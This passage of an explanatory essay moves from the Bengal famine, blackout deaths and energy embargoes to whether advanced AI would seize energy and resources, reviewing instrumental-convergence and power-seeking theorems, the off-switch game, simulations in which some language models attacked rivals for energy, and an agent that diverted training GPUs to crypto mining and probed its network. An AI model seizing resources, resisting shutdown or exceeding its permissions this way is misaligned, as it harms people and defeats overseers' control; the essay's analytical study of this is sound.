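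| February 1943 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.9 kg |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.6 kg |
| December 1943 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 2.0 kg |

In May 1943 a day's pay bought about as much rice as one adult needs in a day, leaving nothing for a family. That figure comes from one locality, but the inquiry's cruder indices for the whole province also show the grain value of labourers' pay falling to about a third of its pre-war level. The price of a haircut, measured in rice, fell by more than four-fifths. Fishermen also suffered because the authorities had confiscated boats that could carry more than ten passengers, to keep the boats from the Japanese.

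In a survey of families in 386 villages, 9.6 percent of fishing families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 4.6 percent of farm labourers' families and 1.3 percent of peasants' and share-croppers' families. This roughly matches the order Sen's theory predicts, since the people who grew rice fared best.

The famine affected Calcutta differently from the countryside. The city's factories made much of India's war supplies, and from August 1942 the government helped employers guarantee food to their staff. Together with arrangements for public employees, these schemes covered more than a million workers and their dependants. The government bought part of the rice in the countryside, and rural prices jumped when its buyers stopped observing price limits in March 1943. By October at least 100,000 starving villagers were living on Calcutta's streets, and the government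 passed an ordinance to remove them.

### Was there enough rice?

Sen calculated that Bengal's supply of rice in 1943 was about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years and 13 percent above the supply in 1941, when there was no famine. After he added wheat and allowed for population growth, the supply per person was about 9 percent higher than in 1941. He concluded that the famine did not result from a remarkable shortage of grain.

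The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, disagrees. He thinks there was a real shortage of rice, though he doubts that anyone can establish its size from such poor statistics. If the rice existed, somebody must have been holding it, but when the government sent tens of thousands of people to look in the summer of 1943, they found only about 100,000 tons in large stocks, in a province that ate roughly 9 million tons a year. Of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July, 43 concerned rice, fewer than for sugar, coal or kerosene. Prices also didn't collapse in 1944, as they should have if speculators had been selling hidden stocks.

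Ó Gráda seems to be right about supply. A normal year's crop gave each adult man fewer than 2,000 kilocalories a day, so the province could not absorb even a modest loss, and the crop estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. But this barely weakens the theory of entitlement, which explains who went without. In Ó Gráda's own regression across 24 districts, the size of the fall in farm output did not explain where most people died. The worst harvests were in the west, but most of the deaths were in the east, where rice sold for much more on the black market.

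The disagreement mattered at the time because a government looks for hoarders if it believes there is enough food, and imports grain if it believes there is too little. Officials in London and Delhi insisted for months that Bengal had enough. In late July 1943 Britain's war cabinet blamed hoarding and offered small shipments of wheat and barley, and in September it refused to divert more ships. Neighbouring provinces were also keeping their grain. Under Delhi's plan for the year, Bengal was to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India, but only 44,000 arrived in the first seven months.

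### Deaths after a blackout

Doctors can usually tell when a fall on a dark staircase or generator fumes killed someone, but they are less likely to blame a blackout for the death of a heart patient whose ambulance came late. Researchers therefore estimate *excess deaths*, the number of people who died minus the number expected from earlier years.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a fairly clean test of how losing power affects mortality, because no storm or cold spell was killing people at the same time. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* compares Spain's daily deaths with a statistical forecast. It estimates 84 excess deaths the next day (95 percent confidence interval 23 to 145) and 83 the day after (22 to 144), each about 7 percent above normal. The Spanish authorities had confirmed seven deaths. *Excess mortality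 attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* suggests that interrupted treatment and delayed emergency care may account for the rest, but leaves open whether people died a day or two after the blackout or officials registered the deaths late.

In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze gas wells and power stations, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths, most from hypothermia. BuzzFeed News analyzed excess deaths and estimated that about 700 people died, with a range of 426 to 978. Both figures include people the storm would have killed even without the blackout.

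*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compares changes in mortality between 231 Texas nursing homes that reported losing electricity or water and 943 others that had the same weather. The mortality rate rose by 0.13 percent more in the homes that lost supply, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.23. If that means percentage points, as the method implies, it is a little over one additional death per 1,000 residents. The gap appeared mainly in the third to fifth weeks, long after power had returned. The comparison depends on the homes reporting their outages accurately, and it can't separate the effect of losing electricity from that of losing water.

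Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and crews needed more than 200 days to reconnect most residents. The first official death toll was 64. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* recounts that a study for the Puerto Rican government later put it at 2,975, and a survey by Harvard researchers at 4,645. The Harvard team scaled up from a few dozen deaths reported by about 3,300 households, so the confidence interval was wide, from roughly 800 to 8,500. Estimates from death records are more precise but have to allow for the many people who left the island. A review of all the estimates, cited in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, favours 3,000 to 3,500. Nobody has shown how many of these deaths would have been avoided if the grid had kept working.

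### How one failure causes the next

Most water systems and sewage works need electric pumps. After Hurricane Maria, about half of Puerto Rico's residents lost water and sanitation services. A gas boiler normally needs electricity for its pump and controls, so a house can lose heating in a power cut even if its gas supply is intact. People also need electricity to refrigerate insulin and run oxygen concentrators.

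Backup generators postpone these problems only while diesel keeps arriving. Deliveries require working pumps at the depot, a passable road, and usually a telephone to place the order. Hurricane Maria had also knocked out the island's mobile and internet services. A month after the hurricane, only 9 of 68 hospitals had power again, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. Dialysis was especially hard to maintain because each session uses a lot of purified water as well as electricity. Clinics ran short of fuel and clean water, and some had to ship in generators and filters from the mainland.

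Food supplies fail more slowly. Fridges warm up within a day and shops cannot take card payments. *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Maternal Health* describes people in Puerto Rico queuing for hours in the heat for food and petrol, but the island could still import both. All of these places received help from somewhere that had electricity.

### If the electricity stayed off everywhere

A small group of researchers uses the term *global catastrophic infrastructure loss* for damage to electricity grids so wide and lasting that industry stops across most of the world. The causes they consider are an extreme solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a coordinated cyberattack, and a pandemic that keeps essential workers at home. No loss on this scale has ever happened, so everything known about its effects comes from models.

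Farms depend on electricity mostly indirectly, through the factories and refineries that make fertiliser, pesticides and diesel. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how losing these inputs would affect yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. It uses a generalised linear model, a form of regression, to estimate how yields vary with the inputs farmers use, and then to predict yields without them. In the first year, with farmers rationing existing stocks, yields would fall by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks had gone, they would fall by 35 to 48 percent.

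An earlier version of the model, in Mörsdorf's thesis *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (2021), estimated yield losses of 10 to 30 percent in the first year and 34 to 43 percent in the long run, so the long-run estimate changed less between versions than the first-year one. In both versions, industrial regions lose the most and much of Africa loses the least, because farmers there already use few of these inputs.

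The figures assume that a field that loses fertiliser would yield as much as one that never had any. The real loss could be larger, because a Kansas wheat grower whose tractor has run out of fuel lacks the tools, seeds and skills of farmers who have always worked without fertiliser. It could also be smaller, because the model does not account for people adapting. A commentator quoted in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* pointed out that farm households respond to economic incentives, and the researchers want better data on how trade and the wider economy would react.

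The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, uses the upper figure. Its *Catastrophic risks to food* says a total collapse of industry could cut staple food production by up to 48 percent. This loss of yield need not mean that half of humanity starves, because about a third of the calories in the world's crops go to animals, and people could eat much of that grain themselves. They would first have to get it from the animals' owners and move it without diesel, so Sen's question of who can command food applies here too.

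### Priority lists and private generators

When supplies run short, someone usually draws up a list of who gets them first. Calcutta's wartime food schemes protected workers whom the war effort needed, but a cook or porter who did not work for a listed employer had to rely on the market. Utilities list circuits to keep on during a blackout, which can protect people by accident, since a house on the same circuit as a hospital keeps its power.

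During the 2021 Texas winter storm, an incomplete list of critical sites made the power shortage worse. Some gas producers had never registered their sites as critical, so utilities cut off their electricity, and the power stations that burned their gas then generated even less. So many circuits were protected from cuts that utilities could not rotate the outages properly, and some neighbourhoods had no power for days while others never lost it. In Harris County, which includes Houston, *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* found longer and more extensive outages in poorer and minority districts. The study inferred outages partly from changes in local activity, which is less reliable than reading meters, and it does not show that anyone chose those districts on purpose.

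Lebanon has been short of electricity for decades. By 2023 the state supplied it for one to three hours a day on average, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Most of the rest comes from businessmen who run diesel generators and string cables to nearby homes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of some 1,200 lower-income households, generator bills took 44 percent of a household's income on average (LBCI, *Generator bills account for 44 percent of income on average*, 2023). The share for the whole country is presumably smaller.

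Even paying customers had no electricity for nearly half the day. When fuel ran short in 2020, some operators limited how much each home could draw, so families had to choose between running the fridge and the washing machine. Others switched off for hours at night (Human Rights Watch, 2020). One couple took their sick baby to an electricity company's office and asked the staff to plug in the machine that gave him his medicine. Almost two-thirds of households in the 2023 survey said shortages affected their ability to keep food cold, and 47 percent said they affected their ability to pump water, according to L'Orient Today's *Electricity crisis is worsening poverty in Lebanon, rights group says*.

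In Lebanon, a generator owner has a good deal of political power on his own street. He decides when the electricity runs, and his customers rarely have another supplier. The energy ministry publishes a price each month, but an overcharged family that complains is usually complaining about its only supplier. The state depends on the same fuel. When its last working power station ran out of fuel in August 2024, the airport, prisons and water pumps relied on private diesel generators for more than 24 hours (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Human Rights Watch's *Cut Off From Life Itself* argues that people have a right to electricity as part of the right to an adequate standard of living. Such a right would give a Lebanese family a claim against the state, which currently has very little electricity to supply.

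### Cutting off another country

Governments have also withheld energy from each other to force a change of policy. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and banned sales to the United States and the Netherlands over their support for Israel. Oil companies weakened the ban by sending Arab oil to other customers and non-Arab oil to the Americans and the Dutch, which spread the shortage among more countries. The cut in output did more harm, and the price of crude roughly quadrupled in three months. Most of the producers lifted the ban in March 1974 without getting the Israeli withdrawal they had demanded. That November importing countries founded the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold reserves equal to 90 days of net oil imports.

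Pipeline gas is harder to replace than oil. Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. During 2022, after invading Ukraine, it cut deliveries until little gas flowed through the main pipelines to the west, and the price in Europe briefly passed 300 euros per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level. Between August 2022 and March 2023, Europeans used 18 percent less gas than their recent average. A mild winter helped, but the reduction came at considerable cost to industry. Germany built its first terminal for shipped gas in under a year. By 2023, Russia's share of imports had fallen to about 15 percent, and European support for Ukraine had continued.

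Some of the replacement gas had been on its way to poorer countries. Pakistan asked suppliers for cargoes in July 2022 and got no offers. Bangladesh could not afford the open-market price, so it stopped buying there and went back to scheduled blackouts. Neither country was involved in the dispute, but like the labourers of Bengal, they lost access because richer buyers needed the same supplies.

The targets that coped with losing supply had stocks, other sellers, money and some months to act. An electricity cutoff leaves the least time to respond. In February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from a grid whose frequency Moscow controlled and joined the rest of the EU's network, without waiting to see whether anyone would use that dependence against them. The preparation took years and required new lines and equipment. A household with only one generator owner on its street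 could not do the same.

### Political voice

Sen has also argued that famines are unlikely in democracies, because a free press and the fear of losing elections push governments to act. Bengal fits the claim fairly well. It had an elected provincial government, but wartime censors held back news of the cyclone for weeks, and a cabinet in London that Bengalis could not vote out made the decision about shipping. Ó Gráda notes that *The Statesman*, Calcutta's main English-language newspaper, repeated the official line for months before its photographs of the dying made headlines around the world in August 1943. He also cites the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, who found that disaster relief in Indian states since independence was more generous where more people read newspapers and governments were more accountable to voters.

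Lebanon fits Sen's claim less well. It holds elections and its newspapers constantly report the blackouts, yet the supply has got worse. Sen was writing about famines, which kill many people quickly and in plain view. A government can more easily delay acting on a shortage that takes a few hours from everyone's day and half the income of the poor. The generators may also have weakened the pressure on politicians, since the most influential families can buy electricity from generator owners, who would lose business if the state restored the supply.

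## Would advanced AI systems try to acquire energy and resources?

In Bengal, Europe and Lebanon, people decided who would go without food or energy, and they had familiar motives such as profit and war. An AI system has no bodily needs and no voters, so it is less obvious why it would take resources. The usual answer is that it would seek energy because it needs it to complete its task.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

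The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea, now known as *instrumental convergence*, in 2012 and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists acquiring resources among these common means, along with self-preservation and keeping one's goals unchanged. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories, even though it has no hostility toward people.

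Applied to energy and set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have goals and will choose actions that serve them.
2. Being intelligent does not make a system want what people want. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*.
3. More energy, materials and computing capacity would help with almost any goal.
4. A capable enough AI could get them, even from people, at a cost lower than their value to it.
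5. Nothing else the AI cares about would outweigh the gain.

Therefore such an AI would probably try to acquire energy and resources, and might leave people without enough.

In his own statement of the argument, Bostrom moves quickly from the third step to the conclusion. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because those things would help with a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that usefulness alone doesn't settle what an agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Few people who pursue money want to rule the world. So showing that energy would be useful to an AI isn't enough to show that the AI would pursue it. That takes a separate argument, and it would take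 a much stronger one to show that the AI would pursue so much energy that humanity permanently lost control.

The third step is the easiest to defend, and part of it is a matter of simple mathematics. Suppose an agent can choose from a set of plans, Π₁, and then gains access to a larger set, Π₂, which includes all the old plans at no extra cost. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out, the best value V it can expect to attain cannot fall:

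sup V(Π₂) ≥ sup V(Π₁)

An agent with a second generator can do at least as well as with one, because it can leave the second switched off, but for many goals the second adds nothing. Real generators also cost money and need fuel, and someone may object to losing theirs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves related results but finds in them only tentative support for a general tendency to acquire resources, because the step from "more options" to "more resources" assumes that generic resources help with any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If slightly raising the chance of success is enough, almost any resource promotes almost any goal, but an agent would then often have very little reason to acquire it.

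### Two attempts at a proof

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) tried to show when an agent would take resources from a place it does not care about. They modeled a universe divided into regions, where the agent cares what happens in some regions and is indifferent to the rest. Acting in a region uses resources and may yield more, and the agent can move resources between regions. Roughly, they proved that if the agent can gain a surplus by exploiting a region it is indifferent to, and could use that surplus to do better elsewhere, then no optimal plan leaves that region alone.

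Suppose an AI cares only about the computers in one valley, and a village in the next valley has a 50-megawatt dam. If seizing and running the dam would use 5 megawatts, the AI gains 45 megawatts, so it takes the dam. If the villagers could resist enough to make the seizure use 60 megawatts, the AI leaves the dam alone. An AI that is merely indifferent to the village would still take the dam, so the village is safe only if the AI values it or if taking the dam would use more power than it provides.

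The theorem assumes an agent that plans perfectly and whose overall utility is the sum of its utilities in each region. It models resistance only as a loss to the agent. The theorem describes what such an agent would do, but it doesn't show that training produces one or that a trained system would be indifferent to the village.

A second set of theorems comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Here "power" means neither electricity nor political influence, but the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. The agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. For a state *s*, the definition is:

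power of *s* = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible rewards, of (best attainable total from *s* − reward in *s* itself)

The first factor stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Subtracting the reward in *s* leaves only future rewards.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent must choose between two branches. One leads to being switched off, a single state that it can never leave. The other leads to a room with two states, and the agent may settle in either. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six different orders. A patient agent goes to the state with reward 3, so it enters the room in four of the six orders and is switched off in the other two. If the room had nine states, the agent would enter it in nine orders out of ten. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one branch offers a relabelled copy of all the futures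 the other offers, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards favour the first branch as the second.

This theorem is about keeping options open, and extending it to energy and materials is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues, as quoted by Thorstad, conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They give little argument for this. An agent trying to keep its options open may well want a reserve of electricity, but it may also want people around to trade with.

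Thorstad's most damaging objection is that the reshuffling doesn't show how a particular system will behave. An agent whose reward for being switched off is 3 will let people switch it off, even if most other orders would have led it into the room. The proportion matters only if goals turn up more or less at random, and developers don't choose rewards that way. He also imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem favours going there. Either developers have a very easy way to retire a dangerous AI, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much alike. The second seems more likely, and it means that the count depends on how finely the modeller has divided up the world.

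The theorem still corrects the common mistake of thinking that an agent would resist shutdown only if it feared death. Having a goal that it can't pursue while switched off is enough. Developers who don't think about shutdown when choosing a reward could easily choose one that favours resistance. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extend the result to some agents that are not optimal, and Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) try to connect it to training, though also under simplifying assumptions.

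### Gans's jungle

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans accepts for the sake of argument that an AI could become able to take everything, and asks whether it would choose to gain that power. He adapts a "jungle" model in which, instead of trading, stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones own. People have strength ranks from 0 to 1. If an AI ranks above 1 and can always use more resources, it ends up with all of them, a result that follows almost directly from the assumptions.

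The more interesting version has the AI start at rank 0 and pay for its strength. Let f(s) be the resources held by people at rank s, and c(y) the cost of reaching rank y. The AI chooses y to get the most from:

(everything held below rank y) − c(y)

The AI keeps gaining strength as long as the next person's resources are worth more than the cost of becoming strong enough to take them. Suppose resources are spread evenly and total 1, and let y be the share of humanity weaker than the AI. If reaching y costs y²/4, the marginal cost never exceeds 0.5 while the marginal gain is always 1, so the AI takes everything and has 0.75 left after its costs. If reaching y costs y², the marginal cost equals the marginal gain at y = 0.5, so the AI stops after taking from the weaker half of humanity. The AI must also use what it has taken from weaker people to fund gaining strength over stronger ones, so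 the first steps must cost almost nothing.

Gans then adds two assumptions that change the outcome. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and it can gain strength only by switching on one whose goal is to gain strength. If a paperclip-making AI switched on such a specialist, it would have the same problem that people had with the paperclip-maker. The specialist would be stronger and have a different goal, so it would take the steel. The paperclip-maker predicts this and never switches the specialist on. It may still use research AIs, since they can't take anything from it.

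The restraint Gans predicts is fragile because the argument compares no paperclips with some paperclips, which treats betrayal as certain. Suppose the AI has one tonne of steel now and would have 1,000 if a loyal specialist seized the rest for it. If it values every paperclip equally, it does better on average by switching on the specialist whenever the chance of loyalty exceeds one in 1,000. A more cautious AI would demand better odds, but the control problem has to be close to hopeless, not just difficult, for the result to hold.

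Gans considers whether the specialist could have the goal of handing over the resources and then stopping, but replies that it could never be sure nobody would need it again, so it might keep accumulating strength. That is a good reason to doubt its loyalty, but not to put the chance of loyalty below one in 1,000. Gans leaves open whether an AI could improve itself directly while keeping its original goals, and accepts that if it could, it might take everything. An AI may not even need to change itself, because it could obtain more chips and run more copies of itself. The copies would have the same goal, so there is less reason to expect them to turn on it.

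The argument also doesn't cover people who build a strength-seeking AI on purpose, as an army might. In other respects, the jungle model is harsher than reality, because its inhabitants can't form coalitions and lose nothing by using strength, whereas people have alliances and police forces. Gans's conclusion that a self-restrained AI could not make people worse off is also doubtful. Such an AI would get its resources only through voluntary trade, but trade between two willing parties can raise prices for others, as rice buyers in Calcutta did for villagers.

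### Would it want them enough?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts the argument's premise that an AI's desires might be anything at all, and asks what they would lead it to do. He points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He then models desires as random numbers. Each possible outcome gets a number for how well it satisfies the AI, drawn independently and symmetrically around the same average. For any two actions with different expected results, the AI is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. For example, every set of desires that favours seizing a power station has an equally likely mirror image that favours leaving it alone.

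With more than two actions, some biases appear, but the only one on Bostrom's list is a bias towards keeping one's desires unchanged. Another is a bias towards leaving less to chance. Suppose one action leads to one outcome for sure, and each of two others is a coin toss between two further outcomes. If the values of the outcomes are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the sure outcome is best about 37 percent of the time and each coin toss about 32 percent. This is because averaging two random values makes extremes rarer, and the best option tends to be an extreme one. Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later, but none towards resources as such. He concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default.

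His third bias partly restores the case for expecting AI to acquire resources, because having electricity in reserve often does leave more choices for later. Gallow accepts that holding resources and keeping choices open can overlap in particular decisions. The model's larger weakness is that it assigns values at random. If every possible world gets an independent score, you can't infer anything about the value of a world with 1,001 paperclips from the value of one with 1,000. Real assignments are rarely like that. People ask for more profit, output or research, and energy helps with all of them. Gallow's result is a good answer to anyone who argues from complete ignorance of an AI's goals, but a poorer guide to an AI whose employer has told it to maximise sales.

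Another objection is that the paperclip-maker's single-mindedness is unusual. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), evolved creatures balance several goals that often conflict, and language models likewise adapt to context instead of pursuing one overriding aim. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, since they may also care a little about people in other countries. This is a real objection to the fifth step of the argument, but it is less reassuring for people who have resources that a moderately ambitious AI wants, because states have taken their neighbours' oilfields without coming close to destroying them.

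### Enough is enough

Many jobs are finite, and acquiring resources can delay finishing them. Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources first would delay the milk. But Gans recounts Bostrom's argument that even a finite job could lead an AI to keep using resources. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it might keep counting and build ever better instruments to check the count.

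The reply works only if the AI has no preference for using fewer resources. Suppose the first count leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of error and the second leaves one in a million. A third count still helps slightly, and an AI with no other goal will make it. An AI that also prefers, even slightly, to use less electricity will stop once another count would reduce the chance of error too little to justify the electricity. Another approach, which theorists call *satisficing*, is to accept any plan that is, say, 99 percent likely to work. This alone gives limited protection, because a plan that begins by seizing the local power station might also be 99 percent likely to work, and the AI would need some reason to prefer a more modest one.

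A different approach is to make the AI defer to people. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017, an AI is unsure what a person wants and can either act at once or let the person stop it. Suppose connecting a new data centre has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the AI asks first and the person knows which case it is, the person allows the connection only when it is worth 10, which raises the average to 6. An AI that wants what the person wants therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. Its incentive to do so shrinks if it is already nearly certain what the person wants or if the person makes many mistakes. Gans notes that the result amounts to saying there is no control problem when the AI and the person have the same interests,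 so it does not help with the paperclip case.

Developers try to produce such interests by training models with rewards for following instructions and accepting correction. Thorstad thinks critics underrate how well this can work, because language models already understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible reasons. But a system's answers may not match what it does when it has tools and a task to finish.

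Training has sometimes gone wrong in this area. Shah and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to harvest trees where trees were plentiful. It learned to cut as fast as possible, and in new surroundings it destroyed the forest. Thorstad argues that such failures depend on the systems being very simple, and should become rarer as training covers more situations. That may be true of most situations, but nobody could fully rehearse putting an AI in charge of much of a country's electricity.

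### Language models competing for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight language models into a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of simple creatures foraging on a grid. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step when it stays put and 2 when it moves. It gains 50 when it lands on an energy source and dies if its energy runs out. Masumori and Ikegami didn't give the models a goal of survival, but they did tell each model that it could share energy, have offspring, or "attack and kill" another agent for its energy.

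In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and none on the grid. The researchers repeated the test with one added sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | With an attack, "game" version | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
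| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sharing column is for the original version. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one-sixth, as six trials per model would produce. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although the published paper links aggression to stronger models.

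Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks under the "game" sentence as a hint of a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model was playing a different role. A prompt that describes starvation and then offers killing as an option resembles many stories, and a model trained on human writing has learned how they go. The attack also gained very little, since 20 stolen units would keep an agent going for at most 20 more steps and no more energy was coming.

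Another test fits instrumental convergence even less well. The researchers told an agent to fetch some treasure, and in one version it had to cross a zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it was not. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed in both versions. According to the theory, an agent protects itself in order to finish its task. The models that disobeyed gave up the task to protect themselves, which looks more like a habit learned from human text, as the researchers also suggest.

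When energy was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents largely stopped moving around once they had enough of it and could have no more offspring, which resembles satisficing. GPT-4o agents kept exploring under the same rules and in the same surroundings. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones. The experiment establishes that some models will take a rival's energy when the situation is desperate and the instructions mention the possibility, but it can't show whether they would look for that possibility on their own.

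An older simulation, GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024), concerns overuse rather than theft. Five language-model agents fish the same lake, which holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit, so the agents could together take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most models took too much and the stock collapsed. Even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Piatti and colleagues traced most of the collapses to a failure to think through the long-term effects of a large catch. The agents did better when a prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. AI agents could thus exhaust a shared supply of water or electricity without any drive to hoard it.

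Better reasoning may not make AI systems more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which each player can pay into a common fund or keep its money and benefit from what the others pay. Some ordinary language models cooperated well, while models trained to reason at length before answering often cooperated less. An agent that thinks further ahead can also see more clearly that it gains by letting the others contribute.

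### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

One real incident comes closer to the theory than any of these games. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent built by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba to do programming tasks with software tools. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning, and their times matched training episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had tried to reach parts of the internal network and had diverted some of the team's graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks did not require them.

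Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the incident to long-standing warnings about instrumental goals. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of using tools during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a system tries things and learns from rewards. For the behaviour to be instrumental in Bostrom's sense, the mining would have to serve some further goal. The paper doesn't identify one, gives no sign that the agent tried to spend the proceeds, and doesn't report how much the agent mined or for how long. An agent trying out many commands might stumble into mining because its training data contained examples of it, which would be a serious security failure but wouldn't mean that the agent planned to make money.

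It is even a little unclear which model was responsible. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but it describes the incident in the part about assembling training data, and it says elsewhere that other models produced some of that data. The team responded by adding examples of safe conduct to the training. This may have helped, but the account of the incident doesn't report a later period without alerts, which would be evidence that it did.

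Still, unlike the simulations, the ROME incident involved real processors and electricity, and no prompt had suggested taking them. It shows that an agent can divert resources without being told to, and that people may discover this through a firewall rather than by watching the agent. To show a lasting drive, researchers would need to find the same system gathering more money, energy or computing capacity than its tasks required, across unrelated tasks, and continuing after it had enough or after people had told it to stop. Neither the ROME incident nor the simulations come close to showing this. Researchers could also test whether the behaviour disappears when the extra resources are useless for the task, which would help to distinguish a means to an end from a habit.

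An AI without any such drive could still accumulate a great deal of energy because its owner told it to make money, and it might pay for all of it.

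## Could AI outbid people for energy in an ordinary market?

Suppose, for illustration, that ten people each earn $30 a year and need 5 units of energy a year for *subsistence*, the least energy, food and shelter a person can live on. At $1 a unit, subsistence costs each of them $5 a year. Then AI-run firms start buying energy, and because they can earn a great deal from each unit, they bid the price up to $20. Subsistence now costs $100 a year, which none of the ten people can afford.

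People who own energy gain from the same price rise. At $20 a unit, someone with a supply of 10 units a year could keep the 5 they need to live on and sell the rest for $100. The price might also never reach $20. If builders can add new supply for $3 a unit, they will keep adding it while the price is higher, so the price stays near $3. The 5 units a person needs then cost $15 a year, which people can pay out of their wages, provided AI hasn't driven those wages down too.

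| Price of a unit | Yearly wage | Units each person owns | Can each person afford 5 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $30 | 0 | Yes, with $25 left |
| $20 | $30 | 0 | No, $70 short |
| $20 | $30 | 10 | Yes, with $130 left |
| $3 | $30 | 0 | Yes, with $15 left |
| $3 | $10 | 0 | No, $5 short |

Economists who disagree about whether AI could price people out of energy largely disagree about which row of the table is closest to the future. That depends on whether supply can expand, who owns the energy, and what people's work is worth once AI can do it. Economists usually assume an answer to at least one of these questions, which is why even careful ones reach opposite conclusions.

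### Korinek's model of people and machines

The economist Anton Korinek models people and machines as the same kind of thing. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he explains in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. Both use up part of what the economy produces to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply work. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, writes total output, Y, as:

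Y = F(human labour, machine labour, T)

F stands for the available technology, and T is a *fixed factor*, an input whose supply cannot readily be increased, such as land or energy. People and machines together absorb everything the economy produces. The *absorption frontier* is the set of all combinations of numbers of people and machines that the economy could sustain indefinitely.

Whether machines leave room for more people or fewer depends on how productive they are. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works out a simple case in which machines do the same work as people:

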